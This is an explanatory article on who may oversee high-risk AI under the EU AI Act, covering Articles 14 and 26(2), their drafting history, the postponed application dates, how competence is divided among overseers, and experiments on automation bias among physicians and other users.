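# Who is fit to oversee high-risk AI under the EU AI Act: competence, training, authority and support

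## What the AI Act requires of the people who oversee high-risk AI

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It classifies AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, bans a few uses, and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages, with the rules for high-risk systems coming last. Many of those rules concern the system itself, including the data behind it, its documentation and its accuracy. Article 26(2), available on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" who also get the support they need. The Act does not define any of these key words.

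The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain two ways a system can become high-risk. First, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the product safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must pass an outside conformity assessment. Second, a system can be high-risk because it is used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can prevent a citizen from getting a loan.

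Suppose a town's benefits office buys a system that reads applications for housing support, estimates whether each applicant qualifies and proposes an amount. A caseworker sees the proposal on screen and signs the decision. The system is high-risk because Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. The European Commission mentions benefit applications when it explains why Europe needs the law. It says that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a prediction, which makes it hard to tell whether it treated an applicant unfairly.

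The company that developed the system and sells it under its own name is the provider. The benefits office, which uses it under its own authority, is the deployer. The caseworker is the overseer if the office gives her the task. (The Act's term is "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies or authorities.) These roles depend on what an organisation does, so they can change. Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary AI tool for a high-risk use. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of a company that creates an AI agent to sift CVs. A benefits office whose IT team sets up a general-purpose chatbot to assess housing claims would be in the same position, and would be responsible for the system's design as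 well as for the people overseeing it.

### Two halves, two addressees

Article 14 requires the provider to design and develop the system, including its user interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who are able to do it. Meeting one of these duties does not make up for failing the other. For example, a caseworker cannot check a proposed amount if the screen never shows the income figures behind it, however well trained the caseworker is. Even if the screen shows everything, oversight will be ineffective if the office assigns it to a temporary worker who is not allowed to change the result.

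Under Article 14(2), the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. Oversight is therefore needed in addition to good data and testing. It also covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the benefits office, that might be a caseworker with a backlog who approves a hundred proposals at once.

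Article 14(4) then has a list of five things that overseers must be in a position to do. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, comes down to this:

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, as far as it matters, and follow its operation well enough to spot and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected results. The caseworker knows, say, that the system copes badly with irregular self-employed income, and notices when refusals in that group jump.
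- (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. The provision singles out systems that give recommendations for humans to decide on, which is exactly what the benefits system does.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.8 could be a probability that the applicant qualifies, or just a rank among this month's applicants. The caseworker has to know which.
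- (d) Decide in any particular case not to use the system, or to override it, that is, to disregard, replace or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. For a benefits system a safe state would presumably mean that new applications wait for manual handling and existing payments go on.

Formally this list binds the provider, who must deliver the system "in such a way that" overseers can do these things. It does not set qualifications for the overseer, and Article 26(2) does not refer to it. Still, it is the best available guide to Article 26(2), which requires "necessary" competence, training, authority and support without saying what they must be necessary for. The obvious answer is the oversight that Article 14 describes. On that reading, competence is whatever a person needs in order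 to do (a) to (e) with this system in this office, and the four requirements together allow overseers to use abilities that the provider can only make possible. For ability (d), for example, the provider can put a "reject" button on the screen, but only the office can ensure that no manager holds it against a caseworker who presses it forty times a week.

### How much oversight, and who arranges it

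Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A system that proposes housing support to a caseworker has less autonomy than one that pays or refuses by itself, and an error about next month's rent does more harm than one about a parking permit. Under Article 14(4), the provider must likewise enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Neither clause mentions the overseer's qualities, but "necessary" in Article 26(2) probably makes those depend on the system too. It would be odd if a riskier system required stronger oversight measures but no more of the people who carry them out.

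The measures come in two types, and a provider may use either or both. It can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, such as a lock that stops any refusal from going out before a caseworker has opened the file. Or it can identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reader for every refusal. In both cases the provider must identify the measures before the system goes on the market. Recital 73, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, adds that such measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in limits it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*).

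The deployer learns its share of the oversight measures from the instructions for use, the provider's document on what the system does, its limits and how to oversee it. Article 26(1) obliges the office to use the system in line with those instructions. Article 26(3) leaves it free to organise its own resources and activities when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The office can choose the caseworker who handles the file, a senior colleague or a small team, and can decide where in the organisation they sit, so a village and a capital city can make different choices.

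That freedom covers only how the office carries out the measures, so the office cannot drop the second reader because he is too expensive. However it arranges the work, Article 26(2) still requires the people who do it to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26(3) also leaves the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law unchanged. If national law reserves benefit decisions for certain officials, those officials must still make them, even if the AI Act would allow a different arrangement.

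### How the wording came about

In the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act, human oversight was almost entirely a matter of system design. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) places it among the requirements for the system, which people should be able to oversee effectively. Deployers, then called "users", had to follow the instructions for use but kept their discretion over how to organise oversight. No article obliged them to choose suitable people. A recital did mention "competence, training and authority", but as something the provider's measures should guarantee where appropriate. This was awkward because a provider has little say over whom a deployer employs.

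The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act*. Its negotiators had already reworked Article 14(4) to clarify that the technical requirements fall on the provider and to keep them from becoming excessive. Their text kept the words competence, training and authority in the recital, where they remain in the adopted Act. It also required users to assign oversight to people with the necessary level of these qualities, but did not mention support.

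Parliament sought to require more of overseers in the amendments it adopted in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* record. As eucrim's *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act* summarises them, deployers would have had to ensure that overseers "are competent, properly qualified and trained, and have the necessary resources" for effective supervision in accordance with Article 14, but only to the extent that the deployer controlled the system. A separate amendment to Article 14 would have required overseers to have sufficient AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed for informed use of AI, along with the necessary support and authority.

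Negotiators had all three versions in front of them in late 2023, when Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) set them side by side. The final Article 26(2) is in substance the Council's sentence with "as well as the necessary support" at the end. Support seems to be what survived of Parliament's longer list. Four things fell away:

- the demand that overseers be "properly qualified";
- the demand for "necessary resources";
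- the sufficient level of AI literacy for overseers in particular (a general literacy duty exists in Article 4, in a milder form since July 2026);
- the express link between the overseer's qualities and Article 14.

The duty is also no longer limited to systems under the deployer's control, which makes it stricter. A benefits office, for example, cannot avoid Article 26(2) by arguing that the system runs on the vendor's servers.

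The loss of "qualified" means that Article 26(2) does not require a diploma, licence or certificate, and a deployer can show competence in other ways. It is weaker evidence that qualifications don't matter, because the negotiators may have rejected the idea or may have thought that "competence" already covered it. The loss of "resources" is similarly limited in effect. A caseworker with four minutes per file and no access to the applicant's documents can hardly be said to have the necessary support, even under the final wording. But a critic of staffing levels as such now has to argue through "support", which is less direct than the argument Parliament's text allowed.

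Lawmakers also reduced how much Article 14 requires overseers to understand. The 2021 proposal required them to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system, which is impossible for a large machine-learning model because even its developers do not fully understand it. Parliament preferred "sufficiently understand". The adopted law requires overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", so they need a sound grasp only of those that matter for their task.

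### Where the law stands in December 2026

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to systems in regulated products a year later, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force days before the first date and postponed both. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Until those dates, no authority can enforce the duty or fine anyone for breaching it. The regulation did not change the text of Article 14 or Article 26(2).

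The legislators' main reason was that supporting measures, above all technical standards, were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard for the oversight requirements of Article 14.

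Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the application date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. This rule covers the type and model rather than each individual unit, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date can go on selling identical units afterwards under the old conditions. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly.

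| System | When Article 26(2) binds the deployer |
|---|---|
| Annex III use, type first marketed on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start of use |
| Annex III use, older type, private deployer | Only after a significant design change |
| Annex III use, older type, intended for public authorities | After a significant design change, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Product under Section A of Annex I | From 2 August 2028, with the same rules for older types |
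| Product under Section B of Annex I, such as machinery | Not directly |

The benefits office will need properly equipped overseers by August 2030 for a system it bought in 2026, even if the system never changes. A private employer with an equally old CV sorter has no such deadline, and could use it for years without coming under Article 26(2) as long as the provider does not significantly change its design. How often this happens will depend on which software updates market surveillance authorities regard as significant.

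The last two rows of the table do not show that the provider's oversight duties, in Article 14, are treated differently from the deployer's, in Article 26. For products in Section A, which includes medical devices (though their place there is disputed), the Commission may relax some duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already protects people equally well. The provider's oversight duties can therefore shrink for some products, while the deployer's stay. The reverse applies to machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly, and instructed the Commission to write corresponding requirements into machinery law. That instruction covers the section containing Article 14 but not Article 26.

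### A human signature does not change the class

Under the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, a system can be high-risk even if it only makes proposals and a caseworker signs off on them. The Commission released the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Data Protection Report quotes the draft's statement that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system counts as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission reasons that classification depends on the system's intended purpose and area of use, which a human reviewer does not change. Oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, so it cannot also exempt them from the class. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document why its system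 qualifies.

The reasoning fits the text of the Act well. Article 14(4)(b) expressly mentions systems that give recommendations for human decisions, which would make little sense if a system stopped being high-risk because a human made the decision. The guidelines carry limited weight, because they are a draft and would not bind anyone even in final form. The European Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. They also give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, a date the Omnibus has since replaced.

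The draft deals only with classification, so it offers no help on the overseers themselves. The Commission promises further guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers, which it had already planned for 2026 in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) dates that plan to early December 2025. The Omnibus then named Article 26 among the subjects on which the Commission is to issue guidelines, but set no date for the Article 26 guidelines.

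As of early December 2026, those guidelines do not appear to have come out, even as a draft. The closest available document is a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers of Annex III systems must complete before they start using a system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission is taking comments on the template until 15 January 2027. A public benefits office would have to describe its oversight arrangements in such an assessment, but for now it has only the text of the Act and the provider's instructions for use to tell it what "competence" or "support" means.

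## Competence: knowledge of the field and knowledge of the system

Two kinds of knowledge could help an overseer do the five things in Article 14(4), and so make her competent under Article 26(2). Domain expertise is knowledge of the field in which the system operates, which in the benefits office means housing benefit law, local rents and applicants' circumstances. Technical AI knowledge is knowledge of AI in general and of the office's own system. It covers how AI systems work and fail, how to measure their errors, and how they drift, or lose accuracy as conditions come to differ from those in their training data.

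### What each of the five abilities takes

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Domain expertise | Technical AI knowledge | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's limits and spot anomalies | Knowing that stricter income rules took effect in July | Knowing the usual refusal and error rates, and which applicants the training data barely covered | Both |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Being able to judge a file before looking at the proposal | Knowing that a system with a good record still makes mistakes, and roughly how often | Some of each, plus self-knowledge |
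| (c) Interpret the output | Knowing which legal condition the warning "household unclear" bears on | Knowing whether a score is a probability or a rank | Both |
| (d) Disregard or override an output | Working out the correct amount | Knowing which kinds of file deserve a second look | Mainly domain expertise |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | Knowing who will miss a rent payment if work halts | Recognising a fault that runs through many files | Both |

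Ability (a) requires both kinds of knowledge because the same signal can have two causes. Suppose refusals of self-employed applicants rise by half in July. An analyst who knows the system's record can tell that the figure is unusual but not whether it is wrong, since the rules may have changed that month. A caseworker would know about any rule change but sees one file at a time, and may never notice the rise.

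Automation bias, the subject of (b), fits neither heading well. It is a human tendency rather than a feature of software, and a data scientist with a backlog has the same reasons to approve an output without checking it as anyone else. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) find the provision out of place among the more technical ones and say it names only one bias, although other biases, exhaustion and poor motivation also matter.

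Point (c) may require little technical knowledge. Under recital 72 of the adopted Act, providers should write their documentation with the "needs and foreseeable knowledge of the target deployers" in mind. If the instructions for use explain what a score of 0.8 means, the caseworker needs no statistics to interpret it. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but never its input, and that understanding the input can matter just as much. A proposed amount can be calculated correctly from last year's income and still be wrong for a woman who lost her job in May. To catch that error, the caseworker has to know which income counts in law and which income figure the system uses.

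Overriding a proposal, ability (d), comes closest to needing only domain expertise, because the caseworker has to know what the right amount would be. Deciding to stop the whole system, ability (e), is different because it means weighing a fault in hundreds of files against three weeks of manual handling. Technical AI knowledge alone isn't enough for any of the five abilities.

Some overseers also need abilities beyond knowledge of the field and the system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest that overseers in hiring and credit scoring may need training in ethical and moral reasoning, while someone overseeing autonomous vehicles may have to stay vigilant for long periods. The benefits office raises ethical questions too, because a rule that refuses everyone with missing papers may be accurate on average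 and still be unfair to people who have just fled a violent home.

### The argument for putting domain expertise first

The main reason for ranking domain expertise above technical AI knowledge is that a person needs some idea of the right output to recognise a wrong one. In a medical example from Sterz and colleagues, physicians with a lot of experience diagnosing a disease may know better when a system has diagnosed it wrongly. How often experts actually catch such errors is an empirical question.

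Spain's agency for supervising AI, AESIA (2025), takes a similar position in a non-binding guide to Article 14. It says the people who work with a high-risk system should be "properly trained in the business process supported by the system", because they evaluate its output and make the final decision. In one of the guide's invented examples, a system proposes financial aid for families. The agency suggests a test mode that inserts deliberate mistakes, such as an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official should notice the mistake, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range. Passing this test requires knowledge of the aid rules and almost no knowledge of machine learning.

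The argument is strongest where a right answer already exists when the official opens the file. For example, a caseworker can recalculate a housing allowance from income, rent and household size. But the system in the Spanish example also predicts which families will fall into social exclusion, and nobody can check that prediction when it is made. An experienced official may predict this better or worse than the system. The only way to find out is to compare predictions with later outcomes, which takes someone who knows how to measure error.

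Sterz and colleagues, drawing on critics of human oversight, note the irony that the experts whom many AI systems are meant to outperform often end up overseeing them. This weakens the assumption that an expert who disagrees with the system is usually right. Their expertise can still be useful, because an official who is less accurate than the system on average may know something about a particular family that the system has no field for.

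### What recital 91 adds

Recital 91 seems to support the opposite ranking. Under it, deployers should make sure overseers have the competence their tasks require, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority". The list includes AI literacy but not knowledge of benefits law, medicine or recruitment.

The sentence gives this ranking only limited support. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot create a duty, and "in particular" signals emphasis, not a complete list. The wording also leaves unclear whether training and authority are parts of competence or separate from it. Treating them as separate fits Article 26(2) better, because the article lists all three individually.

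According to Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers*, a European Commission Q&A document explains that AI literacy goes beyond technical knowledge. What it involves depends on the context, including the people the system affects. A caseworker can therefore be AI-literate without being able to build or test a model. She would need to know, for example, that the system learned from past decisions and may repeat their mistakes.

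The lawmakers named only AI literacy, plausibly because they could take other kinds of competence for granted. A benefits office, for example, already hires people who know benefits law, but they may know nothing about AI when the system arrives.

The Digital Omnibus has made the recital more useful. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff (SpringLex, *Article 4 AI literacy*, 2024). They now only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4 AI Act AI literacy*). The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats this on its *AI literacy* page and notes that the Act does not prescribe any standard training either.

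The relief from having to reach any particular level applies only to "this obligation", meaning the general one in Article 4. Article 26(2) still requires caseworkers who oversee the system to have the necessary competence. Read with recital 91, it sets a minimum: an expert in housing law who knows nothing about AI is not competent to oversee the system. Meeting the recital's requirement does not make a data scientist able to judge a housing claim.

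### Four conditions of effective oversight

Knowledge is only part of what an overseer needs. Sterz and colleagues, whose team combines psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They then ask when a person can reliably do that, and count an overseer as effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an office that ignores her corrections.
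- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can step in and what would follow. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control: she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it through. Lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for other interests. The team's example of someone who fails here is a racist who overrides a university admission system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

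The team deliberately left competence off its list of conditions for effective oversight. Someone is competent at a task, roughly, if she knows what to do and is able to do it, so competence overlaps with the conditions on the list. It makes an overseer more likely to gain and keep the knowledge she needs, maintain her self-control and use her power well. Without it she will probably be ineffective, but competence doesn't guarantee effectiveness. A caseworker who oversees the system well with thirty files on her desk may oversee it badly with three hundred.

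On a common philosophical account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. The team therefore sums up its view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". So signing a benefits decision does not make a caseworker morally responsible for it if she could not have known that the amount was wrong or could not have changed it. The team warns against applying this view to law, where definitions of responsibility vary.

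Power and knowledge may also affect each other. In a drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The finding concerns perceived knowledge, but it suggests that an office that trains its caseworkers and then never lets them change a result may undo part of the training.

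Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in the AI Act. They connect abilities (a) and (c) with epistemic access, (d) and (e) with causal power and self-control, and the four requirements of Article 26(2) with epistemic access and causal power. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent because the Act deals with what people do, not their motives. A deployer can still influence intentions. Sterz and colleagues point to role conflicts, which in the benefits office might affect a team leader who has to both clear the backlog and catch unfair refusals. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into work design, adds that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, though design may not stop someone with bad ones.

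The team deliberately does not specify how much knowledge or power is enough to meet the four conditions, because that depends on the context.

### One person with both kinds of knowledge, or several people

Some of the Act's wording suggests that every overseer needs both domain expertise and technical AI knowledge. Article 14(4) lists the five abilities together, for the same people, and does not suggest that they can be divided among overseers. Recital 73 switches to the singular: the system should help "a natural person" decide if, when and how to intervene.

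Requiring every overseer to master both the field and the system would make the Act unworkable for most deployers. Few people can both recalculate a housing allowance and test a model for drift, and a village may employ none of them. A less demanding requirement is more convincing, under which each overseer knows what her own task requires in depth and enough of the other subject to follow the instructions for use and notice when to call a colleague. The abilities in Article 14(4) apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for such differences.

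A deployer seems free to divide the rest among several people. Article 26(2) has it assign oversight to "natural persons", in the plural. That is weak evidence on its own, since laws often use the plural for duties that one person can perform, and an office with a single overseer surely doesn't breach the article. But the plural does allow for a team, and so does the deployer's freedom under Article 26(3) to organise its own resources. Article 26(5), as given on the European Commission's page for the article, also supports this. It makes the deployer as an organisation responsible for monitoring the system and for informing the provider and the authorities of risks, so the office can give that work to someone who never decides on an application.

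Article 14(5) is harder to reconcile with dividing competence between people. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify it. An exception covers some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The lawmakers wanted two competent people to make the same check, rather than two people who make up for gaps in each other's competence. The more natural inference is that each overseer must be competent for the check he or she makes, though one could also infer that every overseer must be fully competent in everything.

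So the text permits a division of competences, although no court has confirmed that reading. AESIA recommends something close to it. It wants a multidisciplinary structure around each system, with business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors among its members. In the aid example a public official validates every award. The officials receive information in plain language about four things:

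- whether they are following the aid policy;
- how accurate the predictions of social exclusion turn out to be;
- whether similar families get similar predictions;
- the details of each prediction and decision.

The technicians who run the system receive the same information, with a technical perspective added. Applicant families, who are not overseers, learn why they were granted a given amount or refused, and what would have to change for the system to accept them.

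The two staff groups share the same facts, which differ mostly in the language used to present them. The caseworker therefore sees the totals, which resolves much of the difficulty over the rise in July refusals. The agency also wants everyone who interacts with the system to be trained in its design, interfaces and governance, and assessed at the end.

The guide is weak authority for Article 26(2) because it explains Article 14, its examples are for teaching, and it is stricter than the Act in one place. The agency expects the people responsible for a system to understand its capabilities and limitations "in detail", while Article 14(4)(a) requires a proper understanding of the relevant ones.

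### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for dividing the work, developed from a 2025 seminar of researchers in several disciplines. It separates the task layer, where people and an AI system do the job, from the oversight layer, where people watch that job and step in. It then divides the oversight layer into at least three parts.

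Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient or a caseworker changes a proposed amount. Systemic oversight involves reviewing how the system performs across many cases, often over days or weeks, and then changing the system or the way people work with it. The paper's example is a system designer who watches for drift and eventually retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer relies on patient reports to order retraining. In the benefits office, an analyst with monthly figures could handle systemic oversight, and a legal officer could handle compliance.

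People in all three layers follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They pass risks they cannot deal with themselves to another layer. A caseworker cannot repair a model that misreads tax forms, but she can report the problem to the analyst. The layers describe roles rather than individuals, so one person can hold several. The radiologist in the example uses the system, oversees its individual outputs and reports patterns to others. A village benefits office could combine roles in the same way.

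Gaube and colleagues and Sterz and colleagues disagree about whether monitoring a system's performance counts as human oversight, although some researchers belong to both teams. In the 2024 paper, it is an extra task that an overseer may take on, while in the 2026 paper it is a separate layer of oversight. If oversight means correcting single outputs, overseers mostly need domain expertise. If it includes tracking performance across thousands of cases, somebody needs technical AI knowledge. The AI Act is closer to the 2026 view, since under Article 14(4)(a) overseers should be able to "duly monitor" the system's operation.

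Even so, a deployer needs less technical AI knowledge than the example of the system designer suggests. The benefits office normally cannot retrain a system it bought. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, Article 26(5) requires it to inform the provider and the authority and to suspend use. Its analyst therefore has to be able to measure errors and describe them to the provider, who is responsible for repairing the model.

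The aim of oversight also affects how much people must know. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the one before. In a handover, people take over when the system fails, so the office needs staff who can still decide applications by hand. Error detection means recognising a bad output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means relying on the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, well enough that the person and the system together do better than either alone. To do this, a caseworker must also know where the system is more reliable than she is. Article 14 does not require deployers to reach synergy, but an office also fails to protect applicants if its staff often override accurate proposals.

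### When nobody holds the whole picture

Dividing the work also creates a risk that nobody connects the signs of a fault. For example, if the tax authority redesigns its income statement, the benefits system might start to misread one line. Ten caseworkers might each correct two or three proposals a week and take them for one-off mistakes. The analyst, who doesn't know about the new form, might see that overrides have gone up and attribute the rise to recently hired staff. The legal officer would see no complaints, because the applicants who received wrong amounts don't know it. The office could then underpay people for months even though everyone is good at their own job.

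Gaube and colleagues say that monitoring gets worse when the relevant signs are hidden, late or scattered across systems. When they tried out their framework on hiring, they also found that two formally appointed overseers might each leave the work to the other. They recommend giving each person explicit tasks and responsibilities, and treat coordination as part of an overseer's ability to act.

The four conditions in Sterz and colleagues apply to individuals, and they help show what has gone wrong in the office. Several people can share responsibility for a risk, but only if each of them has the power, the knowledge and the self-control to deal with it. Nobody in the office has all three for the misread tax form. The caseworkers can change single amounts but do not see the pattern. The analyst sees part of the pattern but cannot interpret it, and may have no power to stop the system.

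This suggests dividing oversight by risk rather than by academic subject. For each serious risk, the office should be able to name at least one person who meets all four conditions. For a wrong amount in a single file, that person is the caseworker. For an error that runs through many files, it must be someone who sees the overrides and the reasons for them, knows enough benefits law to understand those reasons, and can have the system paused. Caseworkers would need to record why they changed each amount, since a count of overrides alone would not have revealed the new tax form.

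A village may have nobody for the second role, and the Act does not make clear whether someone from outside can fill it. For biometric matches, recital 73 explicitly allows the two verifiers to belong to different organisations, and Gaube and colleagues also expect oversight to involve more than one organisation. Several villages could probably share an analyst if their caseworkers know whom to call and each village gives the analyst the power to have its system paused. Each village would remain the deployer of its own system, and so would still have to ensure that the analyst is competent.

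## What experiments show about expertise and AI training

In most experiments on this subject, researchers give people a series of cases with advice from an AI system, make some of the advice wrong on purpose, and count how often people follow it. People over-rely on the system when they accept wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. If an overseer's expertise reduces one of these mistakes but increases the other, the people affected by the system may be no better off. The participants are mostly doctors or people recruited online, and the tasks are short, so the results apply to Article 26(2) only by analogy.

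### A course in AI literacy did not make physicians immune

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) is the most direct test of AI-trained professionals. Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what large language models (the AI behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave half of the physicians recommendations without errors and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

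Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with flawed advice, scores on those fell by about 28 points. The physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

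So physicians can still show automation bias after 20 hours of AI training. We cannot tell from the trial whether the course helped, because all 44 physicians had taken it and untrained ones might have done worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from correct advice helping one rather than wrong advice harming the other.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested an aid that physicians use during the task. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language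 models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Everyone in this trial knew from the course that language models make mistakes. The rating added a hint about which recommendations to recheck. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, and a physician who follows the light is still relying on AI. Even so, the result is a reason to expect a warning on a particular file ("income data older than six months") to help more than another general reminder that the system can be wrong.

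### Knowing about AI and knowing when it is wrong

Technical AI knowledge might make people overconfident. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (journal version titled *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use ChatGPT-4o to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants solved about 13 problems on average, three more than people in an earlier study who worked without AI, but they believed they had solved 16.5. Those who rated their own technical understanding of AI higher on a questionnaire overestimated their scores more.

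Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes one of the researchers as saying that "Higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". This is a strong claim to base on a correlation of 0.21, which means that differences in claimed technical understanding account for only about 4% of the differences in overestimation. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use of AI, had no significant link to overestimation. The questionnaire also measures what people think they know, so it may partly reflect general self-confidence.

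Two less publicised results from the same study matter more for oversight. Participants' claimed technical understanding had almost no correlation with how many problems they solved (−0.06). Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, so it gave them little idea of which answers to recheck. People with higher AI literacy were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in a second study with 452 participants, even a bonus for accurate self-assessment did not correct the overestimation.

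Training can correct overconfidence without making people better at catching errors. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five experiments with 1,074 participants in total. In one, 249 people solved logic tasks with AI advice, and some took a tutorial. Among those who had misjudged their own performance, the tutorial group's average self-assessment error fell by about a third. But when the AI's advice was wrong, the tutorial changed accuracy by only −1.4 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from −8.9 to +6.0, so a modest benefit is possible.

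A certificate from an AI course therefore gives a deployer only weak evidence that someone can spot a wrong output. Technical AI knowledge may still be useful for other kinds of oversight. All these experiments had people judge single cases, and none tested work like that of the analyst in the benefits office, who uses technical AI knowledge to measure errors across thousands of files.

### Domain expertise protects some people more than others

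The evidence for domain expertise is better, though the studies are small. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 doctors training to be radiologists. Ten were in their first three years of training, and ten were in their last two and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each read 15 invented breast-imaging reports with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was wrong in about half the cases, and recommended what to do next. Wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced trainees, but the junior trainees' accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, and from 92% to 48% in cases of cancer.

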